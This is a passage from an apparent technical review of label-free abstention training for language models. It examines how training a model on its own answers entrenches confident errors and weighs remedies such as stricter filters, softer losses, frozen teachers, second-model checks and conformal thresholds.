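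The model could see its earlier answer and feedback in these rounds, but its weights did not change. The result therefore shows that a model can become overconfident by rereading its own output, which is different from being trained on it. Huang, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on a separate set of self-correction examples, which improved the Llama model's calibration but worsened the other model's. Their advice on correcting the problem is unclear, since the abstract favours recalibrating after every round but the results favour recalibrating once at the end.

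### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have tracked individual confident errors through label-free abstention training. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that their method trains the model to repeat its confident wrong answers, but they don't report whether those answers became more probable. The error rates from their own-answers control don't show how confident the model was in its errors.

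The closest available data come from An and Xu, who sorted questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, then counted how often the trained model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained in each group. We can estimate these counts for semantic entropy fine-tuning on ParaRel from the summary scores they published for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test set | Share of initial errors the model then withheld | Share of initial right answers it then withheld | Wrong answers left, as a share of all questions |
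|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | about 90% | 36–39% | about 5–6% |
| TriviaQA | about 98% | about 79% | about 1% |

On TriviaQA, the original model answered 48% of all questions wrongly, and the trained model only about 1%. The trained model must have abstained on nearly all the questions the original got wrong, including any it got wrong confidently, but it also lost about four fifths of the right answers. In this case, training suppressed any confident errors by making the model abstain on almost everything outside its training material.

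On ParaRel, the model kept most of its right answers and some of its wrong ones. These remaining errors are the most likely to have hardened. An and Xu did not split them by confidence or resample them after training, so it is unknown whether the model gave those wrong answers more consistently than before.

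## Which changes to the training procedure carry over?

Researchers in semi-supervised learning have developed many remedies for confirmation bias that need no extra labels. They choose pseudo-labels more carefully, train on them less forcefully, or control which version of the model produces them. None of this can supply a missing fact. The most such a remedy can do for a confident error is to keep it from hardening or help the model rank it below its right answers. (Two remedies from image classification drop out at once. Mixup blends pictures, which has no obvious equivalent for questions, and a minimum number of labelled images per batch requires labels.)

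### Stricter thresholds

The simplest filter, which *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) calls greedy pseudo-labelling, keeps a pseudo-label only if the classifier's confidence in it passes a threshold. Rejected images drop out of that round of training. The abstention recipes instead turn rejected answers into "I don't know" targets, so a stricter threshold also lowers coverage.

As in the invented set of 1,000 questions, a stricter threshold removes doubtful labels but keeps self-consistent errors, which already have the best possible score. It still helps somewhat, because the errors it removes are the ones in which training could raise the model's confidence the most.

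A developer could also leave borderline questions out of training. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this for abstention fine-tuning in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 labelled TriviaQA questions to predict from hidden states whether a model would answer correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on the quarter of the remaining questions that lay farthest from the probe's boundary. With this training, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 on TriviaQA, measured by the reliability score that An and Xu also used. Training on an equally large group at intermediate distances gave 74.6, and training on the quarter nearest the boundary gave 73.2.

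Even stricter filtering didn't help. Keeping 12.5% of the questions gave 73.4 and keeping 6.25% gave 68.1, probably because too few examples remained. Keeping 75% gave 75.4, so leaving out borderline cases gained about two points at best.

This method also depends on labels to avoid reinforcing confident errors. Questions on the "answer" side of the boundary get the reference answer as their target, so training corrects any confident error that passes the filter. A label-free version would train the model to repeat the error. An and colleagues tested an agreement filter, which kept a question only if all ten sampled answers were right or all ten were wrong. It scored 76.2, compared with 75.0 for ordinary R-Tuning. Without labels, this filter would put a question with ten identical wrong answers on the "answer" side instead of the "I don't know" side.

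Two experiments suggest that strict filters don't stop a model from becoming overconfident over many updates. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) ran Tent, the entropy-minimisation method described earlier, on photographs with artificial snow, using only the images with the lowest entropy. Accuracy rose briefly but still collapsed. In the five-round self-training experiment, Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of each round's answers in only one run. That run ended with average confidence 4.6 percentage points above accuracy, compared with 0.3 points below when they kept a random half.

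*Calibrated Adaptive Teacher for Domain Adaptive Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* (2023) attributes the weakness of confidence filters to poor calibration. Poor calibration is only part of the problem, because recalibration would still leave wrong answers that the model gives consistently ranked among the right ones.

### Uncertainty-aware selection

*In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, 2021) added a requirement that confidence be stable as well as high. According to *An Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Selection Framework using Regularized Conformal Prediction* (2023), the method measures stability with dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units. The network predicts several times with different units switched off, and the spread of the predictions is its uncertainty.

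Suppose five such passes give one pseudo-label probabilities of 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, and give another 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.59. Both average 0.90, so a confidence threshold can't separate them. Their standard deviations are about 0.01 and 0.16, so a limit of 0.05 would keep only the first.

The method also creates negative labels, such as "not a truck", for classes with a stable low probability. These would be of little use for abstention, because making unlikely answers even less likely only strengthens the answer the model already prefers.

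*Seq-UPS* (2022) extended the approach to reading text in images, where the network outputs one character at a time. It measured uncertainty for both characters and whole words, and outperformed earlier methods on handwriting and on photographs of text such as signs. But the image shows the right answer, and different versions of the network may well read a smudged letter differently. A factual question doesn't contain its answer, so a language model could give the same false answer whichever units are turned off.

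Varying the wording of the question is more promising than varying the network. Sampling two answers to each of five wordings takes about as much generation as sampling ten answers to one wording. It would assign an "I don't know" target to many of the prompt-dependent errors that Simhi and colleagues found, but it would still miss misconceptions that persist across every wording.

The filter may not be the best use of the extra information even for images. In *Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), adding the filter to a standard method made training more cautious, but the paper's own method did better by training on sets of plausible probabilities instead of single labels.

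### Balancing the mix of answers

Self-training on images tends to favour common classes. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) describes how large classes can gradually come to dominate the pseudo-labels. One remedy is to give each class its own threshold and lower it for difficult classes, so that they contribute examples early in training.

Copying this recipe directly would be a mistake because, if the classes were subjects, it would lower its threshold for the subjects on which the model is least sure. It would then train the model to answer questions about obscure villages on weaker evidence than questions about capital cities.

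Open factual questions have no known distribution of answers to balance, but a developer can set the ratio of answers to abstentions in the training data. An and colleagues varied this ratio in a training set of 20,000 questions. As the share of answers rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ, and weaker on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. The ratio therefore controls coverage, but it doesn't teach the model which answers are wrong.

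Counting existing abstentions towards the 30% quota could prevent the loss of coverage described in the previous section, where each round turned another 300 of the 1,000 questions into abstentions. The first round would fill the quota, and coverage would stay at 70% in later rounds.

### Softer targets

Confidence-regularised self-training, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes the pseudo-labels themselves less certain. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) explains that it replaces a target with all its probability on one class by a smoother one. Another form leaves the targets alone and penalises confident predictions. *Two-phase Pseudo Label Densification for Self-training based Domain Adaptation* (2020) writes the loss as

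L = (loss on true labels) + (loss on pseudo-labels) + α × (confidence penalty)

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

For a kept answer with probability p, a hard target pushes the raw score up by 1 − p, while a smoothed target of 0.9 pushes it by 0.9 − p. The smoothed push is +0.20 at p = 0.70, zero at 0.90, and −0.09 at 0.99. This caps confidence, but it also pulls every kept answer towards 0.90. If each question had its own parameters, answers that started at 0.70 and 0.99 would both end at 0.90, and a later filter could no longer use the difference between them.

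The abstention recipe of Tjandra and colleagues already draws ten samples per question, so it provides a better soft target without extra sampling. If nine samples are "1912" and one is "1911", the developer can train on all ten. When the model's probability p for "1912" is 0.90, the average push on "1912" is then zero, compared with +0.10 if "1912" is the only target.

The threshold introduces a bias because it selects questions whose samples happened to agree. An answer with a true probability of 0.70 sometimes appears in nine of ten samples, and training on those samples would still raise its probability by 0.20. Drawing fresh samples after the selection would remove this bias.

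### What worked over five rounds

In the same five-round experiment, Sumit and colleagues tested several gentler ways of training a model on its own answers.

Truncated cross-entropy leaves a token out of the loss if the model already gives it a probability above 0.9. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so tokens it already predicts well get little weight. Another version trained the model on two samples per question, drawn without top-p truncation.

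The table gives averages over three runs. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. It is measured with the temperature that calibrated the original model.

| Training | AUROC | Gap | Average precision | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.711 | about 0 | 0.782 | 0.867 |
| Standard, two passes | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
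| Half the answers, two passes | 0.721 | −0.003 | 0.757 | 0.817 |
| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.781 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.752 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.811 | 0.908 |
| Two samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.798 | 0.883 |

Training for one pass over the data, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus all kept the model close to calibrated, but none significantly raised AUROC above standard training. Training for one pass also preserved average precision, which standard training reduced. It is the easiest change to recommend because it requires nothing extra.

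Focal loss and two samples per question improved the ranking of answers by confidence but made the model underconfident. That tradeoff is good for abstention because a developer can lower the threshold to correct for underconfidence, but can't fix a bad ranking that way. With focal loss, the model got about 11 of its 120 most confident answers wrong, compared with 16 before training.

The ranking gain may not come from focal loss itself. Training with focal loss gave an AUROC only 0.021 higher than training on half the answers, and three runs are too few to distinguish that difference from noise. All these results come from one small model, and Sumit and colleagues didn't correct their significance tests for multiple comparisons.

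The two losses would behave differently once abstention targets are present. With γ = 2, focal loss gives a weight of 0.0001 to a kept answer that the model assigns probability 0.99, and a weight of 0.98 to a new "I don't know" target that it assigns probability 0.01. Abstention targets already dominate early training, so focal loss could make excessive abstention worse.

Truncated cross-entropy looks safer because it protects kept answers without pushing them towards certainty. It doesn't train on a kept one-token answer while the answer's probability is above 0.9, but starts again if training on abstention targets lowers the probability below that. An error at 0.70 would still be reinforced, but only until its probability reached about 0.9.

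#### Recalibrating without new labels

Sumit and colleagues also found a three-step method, which they call entropy matching, for undoing the change in confidence after training.

1. Fit a temperature to the original model, using labels, and record the average entropy of its calibrated predictions on a set of questions.
2. Let the trained model predict answers to the same questions.
3. Choose the temperature that brings the trained model's average entropy back to the recorded value.

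Only the first step needs labels, and a developer does it once. For focal loss, entropy matching cut calibration error from 0.147 with the old temperature to 0.094, almost as low as the 0.091 from a temperature fitted on fresh labels. Across the different kinds of training, the errors from the two methods were within 0.010 of each other except for label smoothing, where the error was 0.102 with entropy matching and 0.081 with labels. Entropy matching also cut the error from 0.247 to 0.057 on an 8-billion-parameter model that was badly miscalibrated after training on reference answers alone.

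Entropy matching can't expose a confident error, because a single temperature hardly changes the order of the answers. It also assumes that average uncertainty should stay the same, but abstention training deliberately changes the model's outputs, for example so that it answers "I don't know" to a third of the questions. A developer would therefore have to compare the original and trained models' answers with abstention ruled out. The method could then restore meaningful probabilities to the answers, which is useful if users see the probabilities.

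### Frozen and averaged teachers

If the teacher, the model that supplies the targets, is always the latest version of the student, one mistake can lead to more in later updates. The teacher's weights can instead be a slow average, for example by keeping 99% of the old weights and adding 1% of the student's at every update. If the student's weights change and then stay fixed, the teacher's weights move 63% of the way to them in 100 updates. Averaging therefore reduces the effect of the student's brief mistakes, but only delays the effect of lasting ones. If the teacher is frozen, changes in the student never affect it.

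*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* is the most thorough test of a frozen teacher on a related task. Its method, SECL, starts from the original model's P(True), which tends to be too high because models readily affirm whatever answer they see. SECL therefore also computes P(True) for alternative answers. It uses the other options on a multiple-choice question, and four alternatives that the model writes itself on an open one. The signal is

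c* = P(True | own answer)^(1/τ) / Σ P(True | candidate)^(1/τ)

where the sum includes the model's own answer. (The main text gives a different formula, in which the signal for Llama-3.2-3B could never exceed about 0.51 with four alternatives. The appendix gives this one, which fits the reported range of values.) Take τ = 1, and suppose the model gives its own answer a P(True) of 0.9 and the alternatives 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The signal is 0.9/2.1, or 0.43, which is much less confident than 0.9.

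SECL then moves the stated confidence c towards the signal in bounded steps:

target = c + 0.5 × (c* − c, limited to between −0.15 and +0.15)

If the model states 0.90 and the signal is 0.30, the difference of −0.60 is limited to −0.15, and the target is 0.825. The limit matters because the signal is noisy on single questions. Training straight towards the signal gave a calibration error of 0.085, compared with 0.052 with bounded steps. The updates change only a small LoRA adapter, which SECL switches off when it computes the signal. The thesis version of *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* notes that this prevents a feedback loop between the adapter and its target.

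#### Better calibration, worse ranking

The test used 2,000 questions in four blocks: school mathematics, general knowledge, school science and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Training cut calibration error by 56% to 78% on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but on three of them it lowered AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The largest drop was on Phi-3.5-Mini, from 0.600 to 0.521. AUROC rose only on Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.510 to 0.587. The frozen signal had an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.718, higher than the trained confidence on every model.

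The difference was largest on TruthfulQA, the block most relevant to blind spots.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, frozen signal | AUROC after SECL | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.301 | 0.818 | 0.454 | 0.372 → 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.729 | 0.343 | 0.267 → 0.210 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.592 | 0.771 | 0.407 | 0.343 → 0.229 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | not reported | 0.552 | 0.287 → 0.038 |

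After training, three of the four models gave higher confidence on average to their wrong answers than to their right ones, though their calibration had improved. These models were right on 50% to 57% of the questions, so giving every answer a confidence near 50% would produce a low calibration error.

The frozen signal did much better, but the multiple-choice format helped it. The alternatives include the right answer, so comparing them amounts to a second attempt at the question. When the model has to come up with its own alternatives to an open question, it may not think of the right answer.

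SECL also used labels to choose τ, although its updates use none. Each model was given the τ that produced the lowest calibration error in preliminary runs, and for Llama-3.2-3B that error ranged from 0.065 to 0.247 depending on τ. The results also depended on the length and order of the question stream. With 4,000 questions, SECL made Phi's calibration worse, and with the blocks in reverse order, it cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama's error by only 16%.

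Replacing the signal with agreement among ten samples raised calibration error to 0.432, from 0.170 without any training, and lowered AUROC to 0.443. The paper attributes this to SECL copying whatever signal it gets, including agreement's overconfidence. Copying can't fully explain the result, because agreement had a calibration error of only 0.093 before training, and a faithful copy would have scored about the same. The training must have somehow distorted a fairly good signal.

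Freezing the teacher carries over to abstention training, and the label-free recipes of Tjandra and colleagues and of Asaria and colleagues already freeze it. SECL's results suggest keeping the frozen signal's ranking as well. Sorting the training questions by normalised P(True) might put more misconceptions in the "I don't know" group than sorting by semantic entropy does, though the model would still have to learn to tell the two groups apart.

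### Conservative entropy minimisation

COME, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives an image classifier a way to remain uncertain while it minimises entropy. It treats the exponential of each raw score as a quantity αₖ, adds these up to get S, and divides the total belief among K classes and an extra "don't know" share u:

bₖ = (αₖ − 1)/S and u = K/S

With three classes and raw scores of 3, 1 and 0, the values of αₖ are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. The beliefs are then 0.80, 0.07 and 0, and u is 0.13. Training lowers the entropy of these last four values, and the classifier can in principle reduce it by increasing u instead of choosing a class.

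Pretrained classifiers start with a "don't know" share, u, so small that it would have almost no effect on training. COME therefore also keeps u close to its pretrained value, indirectly, by treating the norm of the score vector as a constant when it computes each update.

The tests used photographs with 15 kinds of severe damage. COME raised Tent's average accuracy from 52.8% to 61.2%. Almost two thirds of this gain came from snow and frost, where Tent had failed badly. On snow, accuracy was 24.5% with no adaptation, 10.5% with Tent and 58.7% with COME.

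A further test separated the two parts of the method.

| Version of Tent | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.8% | 10.6% |
| With the "don't know" share only | 52.7% | 10.4% |
| With the constraint only | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| With both | 61.2% | 51.7% |

Adding an option to be uncertain did not help by itself. Staying close to the original model's uncertainty accounted for nearly all the average improvement, and using both changes together mattered in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on confidence, but with 1,000 classes the limit is too close to 1 to matter in practice. The case for COME therefore rests on its experiments.

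The constraint is worth carrying over. For kept answers, it would mean that if a model's votes split seven to three between two dates before training, they should split about the same way afterwards. Semantic entropy could then still detect any error it could detect before training. The constraint would not make the model less certain of an error when all its votes agree on it. The evidence so far also comes only from image classifiers, where adaptation also corrects for damage to the image.

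### Resets and early stopping

Resetting a model to its original weights removes any damage from training, but also whatever the model has learned. In the *COME* experiments, a method called SAR, which ignores images with high entropy, averaged 54.2% accuracy when it adapted to each type of image corruption separately. In one continuous run through all 15 types, it averaged 30.4% and fell to 0.1% on several of them. Tent did better in the continuous run, averaging 59.8% compared with 52.8% in separate runs, so resetting it for each type would have lowered its average by seven points. In the SECL experiment, resetting after every question raised calibration error from 0.050 to 0.237.

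Restarting each round from the original weights makes no difference when abstention training has only one round. With repeated rounds, a developer could restart this way, but the new targets would still carry over errors from the model that generated them. Resetting the targets as well would prevent those errors from building up, but it would only repeat the first round.

In the simplified model from the previous section, kept errors become entrenched faster than the language model learns to abstain. This weakens the case for stopping early, which otherwise seems more attractive because every training step can raise the probability of a kept error.

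| Training target | Start | After five steps | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept answer | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| "I don't know" | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

Stopping training halfway avoids only about a quarter of the hardening of confident errors and loses nearly half of the progress on abstention. Real models probably do better, because questions share parameters and learning to abstain on one spreads to others. A developer without labels would also struggle to tell when to stop, since the training reward may not indicate this, as in majority-vote training.

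### Training only on the abstentions

All the recipes described so far train on kept answers because a model that sees only "I don't know" targets would probably abstain on everything. An and colleagues saw early signs of this when they lowered the share of answers in the training set. But the model already gives the kept answers, so training only needs to prevent them from changing and doesn't have to use them as targets.

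A developer could train on the abstentions alone and add a penalty for departing from the original model on the questions it was sure about:

L = −Σ log p("I don't know" | unsure question) + β Σ KL(original ‖ trained | sure question)

For a one-token answer whose probability was originally p₀ and is now p, the penalty pushes the raw score by β(p₀ − p). This push is zero at the start of training. If abstention targets lower a right answer's probability from 0.70 to 0.50, the push becomes 0.20β and helps to restore it. The penalty protects a wrong answer that starts at 0.70 in the same way. Under the usual recipe, both answers would start with a push of +0.30 towards certainty.

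The change would therefore prevent most hardening on the training questions but leave the blind spot as it was. A 7–3 split would also stay roughly 7–3, so a later filter could still use that information, which the usual recipe destroys. The extra resources needed are modest. With LoRA, switching off the adapter recovers the original model, so the developer doesn't need to store a second one.

None of the label-free recipes described above trains this way, so the evidence comes from related experiments. The constraint in COME supports the general idea. The closest test on language models is in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, which added a similar penalty to SECL. With β = 0.01, calibration error fell slightly on Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.050 to 0.044, but rose from 0.056 to 0.127 on Gemma and from 0.110 to 0.144 on Phi. With β = 0.1, all three models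 ended close to the calibration error they had before training.

These results are less discouraging for the abstention version, where the penalty and the rest of the loss would apply to different questions. SECL's penalty resisted change on the same questions whose stated confidence the training was trying to alter, so the two parts of the loss worked against each other. In the abstention version, they would still conflict when a question the model is unsure about resembles one it is sure about, and β would determine which has the stronger effect. A developer could choose β without labels by checking that the model still gives its original answers to new questions it was originally sure about.

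The verdicts below concern abstention training specifically. A change can be valuable for image classifiers and still do little here.

| Change | Effect on confident errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Limits hardening but keeps self-consistent errors | Carries over in part, at the cost of coverage |
| Uncertainty-aware selection | Could catch errors that depend on the wording | Worth testing with paraphrases |
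| Balancing answers and abstentions | None directly | Useful for controlling coverage in repeated rounds |
| Smoothed targets | Cap confidence but blur the ranking | Training on all the samples is better |
| One pass, truncated cross-entropy, entropy bonus | Limit hardening | Carry over, with one pass the cheapest |
| Focal loss, two samples per question | May rank errors lower | Promising, but focal loss risks excessive abstention |
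| Entropy matching | Restores average confidence without reordering answers | Useful when users see probabilities |
| Slowly averaged teacher | Delays hardening | Little reason to prefer it to a frozen one |
| Frozen teacher | Stops errors from feeding back into the signal | Carries over, and the main recipes already use it |
| COME's constraint | Should keep uncertain errors visible | Carries over in principle, with evidence only from images |
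| Resets and early stopping | Undo or limit hardening, along with learning | Weak for a single round |
| Abstention targets only, with a penalty for other changes | Should leave errors as they were | The best candidate for a direct test |

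## What information from outside the model reaches the blind spots?

If a model always gives the same wrong date, it takes information from outside the model to reveal the error, because changes to the training procedure can't. The outside source can reveal the error only if it doesn't make the same mistake. If a second model also answers "two years" to the question about accident claims, the error looks better supported than before.

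### Co-training and independent errors

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) uses two sources of information to make up for a shortage of labels. Its example is sorting web pages, which a program can judge by the words on the page or by the words in links that point to it. In co-training, two classifiers, one for each source, first learn from a few labelled pages. Each classifier then labels the pages it is most confident about, and the other trains on those labels.

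The method assumes that each view is enough to classify a page by itself and that the two views are independent within each class. For example, once you know that a page is a course page, its text gives no further clue to the wording of its links.

Independence lets one classifier correct the other. Suppose the text classifier mislabels 10% of course pages. If its mistakes are unrelated to the links, they are spread evenly over every kind of link wording. Most course pages with any given wording still have the right label, so the link classifier learns the right rule. But if the mislabelled pages all have similar links, the link classifier learns to mislabel pages with those links.

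Two language models are only loosely equivalent to two views. Both get the same question, so any independence has to come from differences in their training, but much of their training text is probably the same.

### How many errors does a second model expose?

In the invented set of 1,000 questions, the model was sure of 650 answers, of which 520 were right and 130 wrong. Suppose it abstains whenever a second model gives a different answer. This catches every confident error except those where the second model gives the same wrong answer. The first model also withholds some right answers, 104 if the second model disagrees with 20% of them, as assumed in the table.

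| Errors the second model shares | Errors exposed | Right answers lost | Answers left | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 117 | 104 | 429 | 3% |
| 60% | 52 | 104 | 494 | 16% |

The error rate was 20% before comparison with a second model. If the second model shares 10% of the errors, the comparison nearly eliminates the blind spot. If it shares 60%, the comparison removes two right answers for every error it removes.

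Published figures appear to support both rows. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

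These percentages have different denominators, though. The 9.6% is a share of all the first model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the second model answers correctly. The 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong. Multiplying it by the share of the first model's errors on which the second is also wrong converts it to the same denominator as the 9.6%. If that share is one half, the second model repeats 30% of the errors and exposes 91 of the 130.

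The 9.6% is also a low estimate of the overlap, because it leaves out questions on which Llama gave the same wrong answer in most but not all of its samples.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* allows a rough version of this conversion for stronger models. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, of which GPT-4.1 got about half wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on ten questions, roughly 40% of its errors, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on six, about a quarter. The sample is tiny, and some answer keys may be wrong, but these figures are well above 10%.

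#### Better models make more similar errors

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after accounting for those similarities. A developer who picks the best available model as a checker may therefore get one that makes fewer mistakes but, when it is wrong, is more likely to repeat the original model's mistake.

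Newer studies of other tasks also find strong overlap between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough numerical estimates. Their errors on individual questions had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, using measures that limit the influence of outliers. Errors in the answer key explained little of this correlation.

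*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. This is weaker evidence of shared false beliefs than it may seem, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they have no false beliefs in common. For example, if two forecasters give every event a 50% chance, their errors are perfectly correlated because they make the same forecasts about the same outcomes.

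*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a minimum error rate that adding more models can't reduce when the models share a source of error. In the invented example, 78 errors that come from a common misconception could remain even after adding a third and fourth model.

The Colombian results show why this is less of a problem for abstention than for voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors are probably not the only cause, since weaker models can also outvote the best one. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, so when the best model was wrong, at least one other model was right about five times in six. A majority vote can lose that right answer, but a system that abstains only has to detect the disagreement. However, requiring all 15 models to agree would also discard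 many right answers.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

A second model can check an answer without writing one itself. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the question and the first model's answer, then measure how improbable it finds that answer. For an answer of T tokens, the signal is

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p₂(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

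where p₂ is the second model's probability. In their example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B finds "1942" improbable. If it gave the answer, as a single token, a probability of 0.02, the surprise would be 1/0.02 = 50. At a probability of 0.8 it would be 1.25.

They compared this signal with two others on pairs of small models where the second model was over five percentage points more accurate than the first. The table shows average AUROC. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

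| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Second model answers differently | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| First model's semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was the best of the three. A second model could still help with factual questions, because these averages cover all errors, and small models make many uncertain ones, which semantic entropy detects well. A developer could use semantic entropy to catch uncertain errors and the second model to catch confident ones.

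On TriviaQA, the second model's surprise was on average 18 times as high when only the first model was wrong as in the other cases, while the first model's own token-level entropy was only 1.6 times as high. A few answers with very low probabilities can dominate such an average, so the AUROC better shows how well the signal works on a typical question.

The method failed on a version of TriviaQA that included source passages, where Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy. The second model's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while the first model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. On TriviaQA, a larger gap in accuracy between the models went with better error detection. On MMLU the gap made no difference, and models of similar size from different families detected each other's errors well.

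These signals need no labels, so a developer could use them to choose targets for abstention training. In the invented set, using a second model that shares 10% of the errors would move 117 errors from the "answer" group to the "I don't know" group. The trained model would still have to recognise similar errors on new questions, and Cheang and colleagues' results suggest this is difficult when the questions are about well-known subjects.

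### A probe that reads another model's hidden states

Tan and colleagues used the low overlap between models to improve their probes. They give the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train one probe on each model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from first model) + λ × (score from verifier)

They used validation questions to choose λ. On self-consistent errors, the verifier raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when they trained and tested the probes on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the datasets differed. It helped in all 16 comparisons.

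AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, with probes trained on TriviaQA. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, catching 45 of the 90 unanimous errors in the invented set at the higher AUROC would mean losing about 38 right answers instead of 81.

The size of the verifier mattered more than its family. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825. Adding either of two 3-billion-parameter verifiers raised this to 0.836 or 0.845, while verifiers with 70 and 72 billion parameters raised it to 0.879 and 0.869. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best λ was 1, so Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states added nothing. The probe may mostly detect whether the larger model can answer correctly, in which case a developer could use the larger model instead.

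Unlike the surprise signal, the cross-model probe is trained on answers marked right or wrong. It is harder to trust on errors that differ from those in its training data.

### Calibrating a model against a weaker one

A less accurate model can still provide useful information if its confidence matches its accuracy on average. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker model to correct the confidence of a stronger one, assuming that the weaker model is calibrated.

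In their example, the stronger model gives half of a set of events a probability of 10% and the other half 70%, which implies that 40% of the events will happen. The reference gives every event 50%. If the reference is calibrated, half of the events will happen, so the stronger model's probabilities can't all be right.

The correction finds the smallest change that makes the two models compatible. With squared distance, it adds ten points to both groups, giving 20% and 80%. Suppose the true rates in the two groups are a and b, which must average 50%. The change in the average squared error is then

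½[(0.2 − a)² − (0.1 − a)²] + ½[(0.8 − b)² − (0.7 − b)²] = 0.09 − 0.1(a + b) = −0.01

since a + b = 1. The improvement is the same whatever the individual rates are. Kong and colleagues prove a general version, in which a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when no set of outcomes could make both models calibrated at once. If the reference is only roughly calibrated, the guarantee shrinks and can disappear.

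They tested the method on three 8-billion-parameter models, using each model's version from before post-training as the reference for the finished assistant. Huang and colleagues found that post-training tends to make models overconfident, so this is a sensible choice. The table shows calibration error on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU.

| Model | Before | After, without labels | Temperature scaling, with labels |
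|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

The method matched or beat the labelled correction on two of the three models. It did worse on Llama, whose reference gave many answers low confidence and so provided less information. A developer needs the reference only to compute the correction.

The main benefit for abstention is that a developer can apply a cut-off to the corrected confidence, for example to have the model answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. But the correction depends only on the stronger model's answer and confidence. If that model picks the same option with the same confidence on two multiple-choice questions, both answers get the same corrected confidence, even if one is right and the other wrong. The method can therefore lower confidence for a whole group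 of answers that contains too many errors, but it can't identify which answers in the group are wrong.

It also works only when the set of possible answers is limited, because the calculation grows with the number of different reports a model can make. Without some labels, a developer has to assume the reference is calibrated.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Labels on a few hundred questions can turn any confidence signal into a rule with a known error rate. Conformal methods do this without assuming that the signal is any good. One version limits the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Given n labelled questions and a limit α, it picks the most lenient threshold for which

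(wrong answers above the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

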